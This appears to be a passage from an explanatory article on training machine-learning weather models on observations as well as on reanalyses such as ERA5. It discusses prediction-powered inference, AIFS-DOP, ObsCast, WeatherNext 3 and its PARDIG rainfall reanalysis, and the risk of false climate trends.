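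Training on fewer years also means fewer examples of rare weather. An event with a 5% chance each year has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in thirty years but only a 30% chance in seven. For the first stages of training, Rasp and colleagues used data going back to 1959 for this network, compared with 1979 for its predecessor. They used only data from 2016 onwards for the final high-resolution stages.

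Recent data can also come from a different model. Real-time forecasts start from ECMWF's operational analyses, so Schloer and colleagues fine-tuned their network on a mixture of these and ERA5. They warn that a network trained on one product may do worse when it starts from the other. The operational system has a finer grid than ERA5, with a spacing of about 9 km. ECMWF also upgrades it regularly, so training on its analyses brings back the changes of model that a reanalysis avoids. When an upgrade was due in May 2026, Rasp and colleagues added test data from the new version, starting in January, to give their network more examples of it.

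### Correct an average with a small trusted sample

Prediction-powered inference combines many model-supplied values with a few measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for researchers who want valid confidence intervals when most of their data are predictions. They assume nothing about the model that makes the predictions, and they tested the method on data from proteomics, astronomy, remote sensing and other fields.

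For an average, *PERRY* (2025), which concerns the evaluation of decision rules, gives the formula as

estimate = (1/N) Σ p(Xj) + (1/n) Σ (Yi − p(Xi)).

Here p(X) is the model's prediction for case X, and Y is a measurement. The first term averages the predictions for N cases without measurements. The second adds the average difference between measurement and prediction in n other cases.

Suppose a model fills 10,000 grid cells of a region with temperatures that average 15.6 °C. Researchers place thermometers in 100 other cells, chosen at random, and find that the model is 0.5 °C too warm there on average. The corrected estimate of the average is 15.6 − 0.5 = 15.1 °C.

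The uncertainty also has two parts. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 3 °C from cell to cell, and the differences have one of 1 °C, the standard error is

√(3²/10,000 + 1²/100) = 0.10 °C.

| Data used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 filled values, treated as measurements | 15.6 °C | ± 0.06 °C |
| 100 thermometers alone | about 15.1 °C | ± 0.6 °C |
| Both, with the correction | 15.1 °C | ± 0.2 °C |

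The filled values alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The correction removes this bias and gives an estimate as precise as one from about 900 thermometers without a model. It is this precise because the model predicts most of the variation between cells, so the differences between measured and predicted temperatures vary much less than the temperatures themselves.

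A poor model can make the estimate worse. If the predictions had the same scatter but no relation to the real temperatures, the standard error would be 0.44 °C, compared with 0.32 °C for the thermometers alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every prediction in the formula by a number λ chosen from the data. With λ = 1 the formula is unchanged, and with λ = 0 it uses only the measurements.

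The method assumes that the measured cases are representative. If most thermometers are in valleys and the model's error is larger on mountains, the correction is too small. The method also needs measurements that the model hasn't already used. ERA5's estimates are already adjusted towards the stations it uses, so comparing it with those stations underestimates its error elsewhere. With a gain of 0.5, an error of 1 °C in the background would shrink to 0.5 °C at the station, and the correction would miss half the error in cells that the station doesn't influence. Using stations withheld from the assimilation avoids this problem.

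Angelopoulos and colleagues also apply the idea to models with a few parameters, such as linear regressions, and in principle it extends to training a network. The corrected loss is the average loss on the filled values, plus the average change in loss when measurements replace filled values in the trusted cases. This loss is dangerous for a network that can memorise single cells. Suppose 100 of 10,000 filled cells are trusted and the loss is squared error. The corrected loss at a trusted cell is then lowest when the network's output is 100 times as far from the filled value as the measurement is. If the thermometer reads half a degree lower than the filled value, the network would learn a value 50 degrees lower. The correction is safer for averages and small models, or for a final adjustment with few free parameters.

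### A reanalysis without ERA5 as a target

A more thorough remedy is to use observations as both the input and the training target. Using them only as input isn't enough. The network in *HealDA*, for example, takes observations as input but learns to reproduce ERA5, so it can pick up ERA5's errors.

ECMWF has worked on forecasting models trained only on observations since at least *GraphDOP* (2024). For this work, it prepared more than 250 billion observations, including some types that ERA5 never used. The observations take up about 2.5 terabytes, compared with more than 6 petabytes for ERA5.

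AIFS-DOP, a later network in this line of work, produced the reanalysis of 1981 to 2022 mentioned in the first section. At six-hour intervals through the record, it estimates the full state of the atmosphere from the preceding 30 hours of observations. Its training targets are observations, so it does not learn from a reanalysis's estimates of the atmosphere between them. The finished maps are still infill almost everywhere, but the infill comes from learned relationships between observations instead of a physics-based model.

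ECMWF checked the result against observations that neither AIFS-DOP nor ERA5 had used. Upper-level winds were about as accurate as ERA5's at equal resolution, and errors for some surface variables were between those of ERA5 and ERA-Interim. The network also learned physical relationships that nobody had programmed into it, such as the balance between wind and pressure patterns and how that balance changes with latitude.

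AIFS-DOP has several weaknesses besides its coarse grid. Its humidity values are too high in very dry air, including in the polar regions and the stratosphere. This may be partly because balloon sensors measure humidity poorly there, so the network has few good targets. Temperatures differ more from ERA5 in some polar regions than elsewhere, small-scale winds are too weak, and parts of the north–south circulation are less realistic. ECMWF presents the method as a complement to ERA5 and ERA6, not a replacement.

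### Microsoft's regional system

*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, May 2026) presents ObsCast, a Microsoft system that uses no output from physics-based models in training or operation. It forecasts temperature, wind, humidity and rain near the ground up to 18 hours ahead, on a grid with points about 5 km apart. Zhao and colleagues trained separate versions for the contiguous United States and Europe.

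ObsCast has two networks. The first turns satellite images, radar data and nearby station readings into a map, and its loss is computed only at map cells that contain stations. The second learns to forecast from earlier observations, using the first network's maps as targets. Most of these target values are therefore infill too, although the network that produced them learned only from measurements. The second network can still learn the first one's errors, as in any single pass.

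Zhao and colleagues compared the first network with RTMA, an American analysis designed to fit station readings closely. The table gives the reduction in typical error relative to RTMA.

| Quantity | Stations used in training | Stations hidden from training |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Dew point | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Wind speed | 31.8% | 17.5% |
| Specific humidity | 34.5% | 31.5% |

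The advantage mostly shrinks by about half or more at hidden stations, but it doesn't disappear. Dew point and specific humidity give surprisingly different results for two measures of nearly the same property. The difference may come partly from specific humidity giving more weight to warm, moist air, and partly from how the researchers converted one measure to the other.

ObsCast's forecasts mostly had smaller errors at stations than those of HRRR, the main American short-range model, but HRRR was slightly better for temperature beyond 14 hours. ObsCast forecast rain better than HRRR for the first four to eight hours. Its errors grew most along the northern border of the United States, where weather enters from Canada and the system has no continuous information about the surrounding atmosphere. A global physics-based model normally supplies that information, so forecasting without one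 leads to larger errors near the edges of the map.

### WeatherNext 3 and its rainfall record

WeatherNext 3 still trains on analyses but adds observations. It uses ERA5 up to 2015 and ECMWF's operational data after that, along with satellite images, station readings, cyclone records and two satellite-based rain estimates. The part that predicts station readings is trained while the rest of the network stays fixed, so it can correct a bias in temperature near the ground but doesn't change what the network has learned about the atmosphere above.

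Rasp and colleagues hid a random 5% of land stations from training. At the hidden airport stations, their model's short-range temperature forecasts scored up to 30% better than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% better than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This is strong evidence that training on station readings helps in regions that have stations, but weaker evidence that it helps in regions without them, because a randomly chosen station usually has others nearby.

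ERA5 still influences which observations the network is trained on. Rasp and colleagues removed training readings that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C, mainly to catch faulty data. The heatwave reading from the island of Skyros, more than 12 °C above ERA5's value, would have failed this check. The check can also weaken bias correction. If stations in a valley are on average 3 °C colder than ERA5, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the check removes about 16% of the readings, and the remaining ones are only 2.4 °C colder on average. Rasp and colleagues did not apply the check to the test data, so the reported scores include these cases.

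For rain, Rasp and colleagues made their own reanalysis, PARDIG. The GPM Core Observatory satellite measures rain with radar along narrow tracks. They trained a separate network to predict these measurements from other satellite data and from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational fields. The network then filled in rain for the whole world from 1999 onwards, and WeatherNext 3 learned from the result.

PARDIG is therefore another filled product, even though its training targets are measurements. The GPM satellite was launched in 2014, so the first fifteen years of PARDIG's record contain no measurements from the instrument it imitates. Errors in ERA5's humidity or wind can also enter through the inputs. If those inputs switch from ERA5 to operational data in 2016, as WeatherNext 3's training data do, PARDIG could change abruptly that year. Rasp and colleagues report that PARDIG agrees better with ground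 radar and gauges than IMERG, NASA's widely used rain estimate, does, but they leave the details to a later paper.

WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts, trained on PARDIG, show why independent tests matter. They improved on earlier global systems by up to 60% when scored against IMERG, 30% against American ground radar and 10% against rain gauges. The model also trained on IMERG, so the first figure is partly circular. The last may understate the improvement, because gauges measure single points.

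The network also adds artifacts of its own. Individual forecasts contain faint hexagonal patterns from its internal grid, and temperatures at station level jump between its six-hour steps. These jumps resemble those between ERA5's assimilation windows. They largely disappear in statistics of the whole ensemble, but anyone who trained a new network on single forecasts would pass them on to it.

### Are trends more stable without a reanalysis?

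Training on observations exposes a network directly to every change in instruments and coverage. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) identifies interruptions, calibration changes and upgrades to the observing network as new vulnerabilities of such systems, and predicts that weather services will adopt these systems cautiously. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that now runs daily on live data, and lists changes in the observing system among the challenges.

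AIFS-DOP should be more stable than ERA5 in one respect. It starts each analysis from the latest 30 hours of observations, so a model's drift can't build up over hundreds of cycles. But a network trained to minimise squared error moves its estimate towards the average of its training data when the input contains little information. Suppose a region was 0.5 °C colder than this average in the 1980s and is 0.5 °C warmer now. If the network recovers 80% of the difference from the average with the early observations and 95% with today's, the record shows 0.88 °C of warming instead of 1 °C. This error can be smaller if many readings together reveal that the whole decade was cold.

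Instrument errors can also enter the trend. During training, a network can learn how a satellite's readings relate to balloon temperatures, which in effect corrects the satellite's bias using the balloons as a reference. A slow drift is harder to learn because the relationship changes over time even though the readings come from the same instrument, so part of the drift can appear in the record as a false trend.

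The published evidence doesn't yet show how large these effects are. ECMWF reports that AIFS-DOP captures the long-term warming of the lower atmosphere and land surface well, along with the effects of volcanic eruptions and El Niño. That makes very large errors unlikely, but the article gives no trend figures or breakpoint tests. Agreement with ERA5 wouldn't be enough to establish the size of the effects either, particularly in regions where ERA5 itself has false trends. ObsCast and WeatherNext 3 are forecasting systems, and their tests cover too short a period to assess trends.

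Using only data from instruments that existed for the whole period, as sparse-input reanalyses do, might help, and newer methods may make this more accurate. *Long-window 4DVar for reanalysis using a differentiable weather model* (2026) used a model that combines physics and machine learning to obtain stable analyses from surface pressure alone. The test covered only three months of 2015, which is too short to check a trend.

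AIFS-DOP is fast enough to allow a more direct test. Researchers could run it twice on 2015 to 2022, once with all observations and once with only the types and locations available in 1981. The weather is the same in both runs, so any difference in average temperature would be a false change caused by coverage. Each run would take only hours, far less time than a comparable experiment with ERA5's system.
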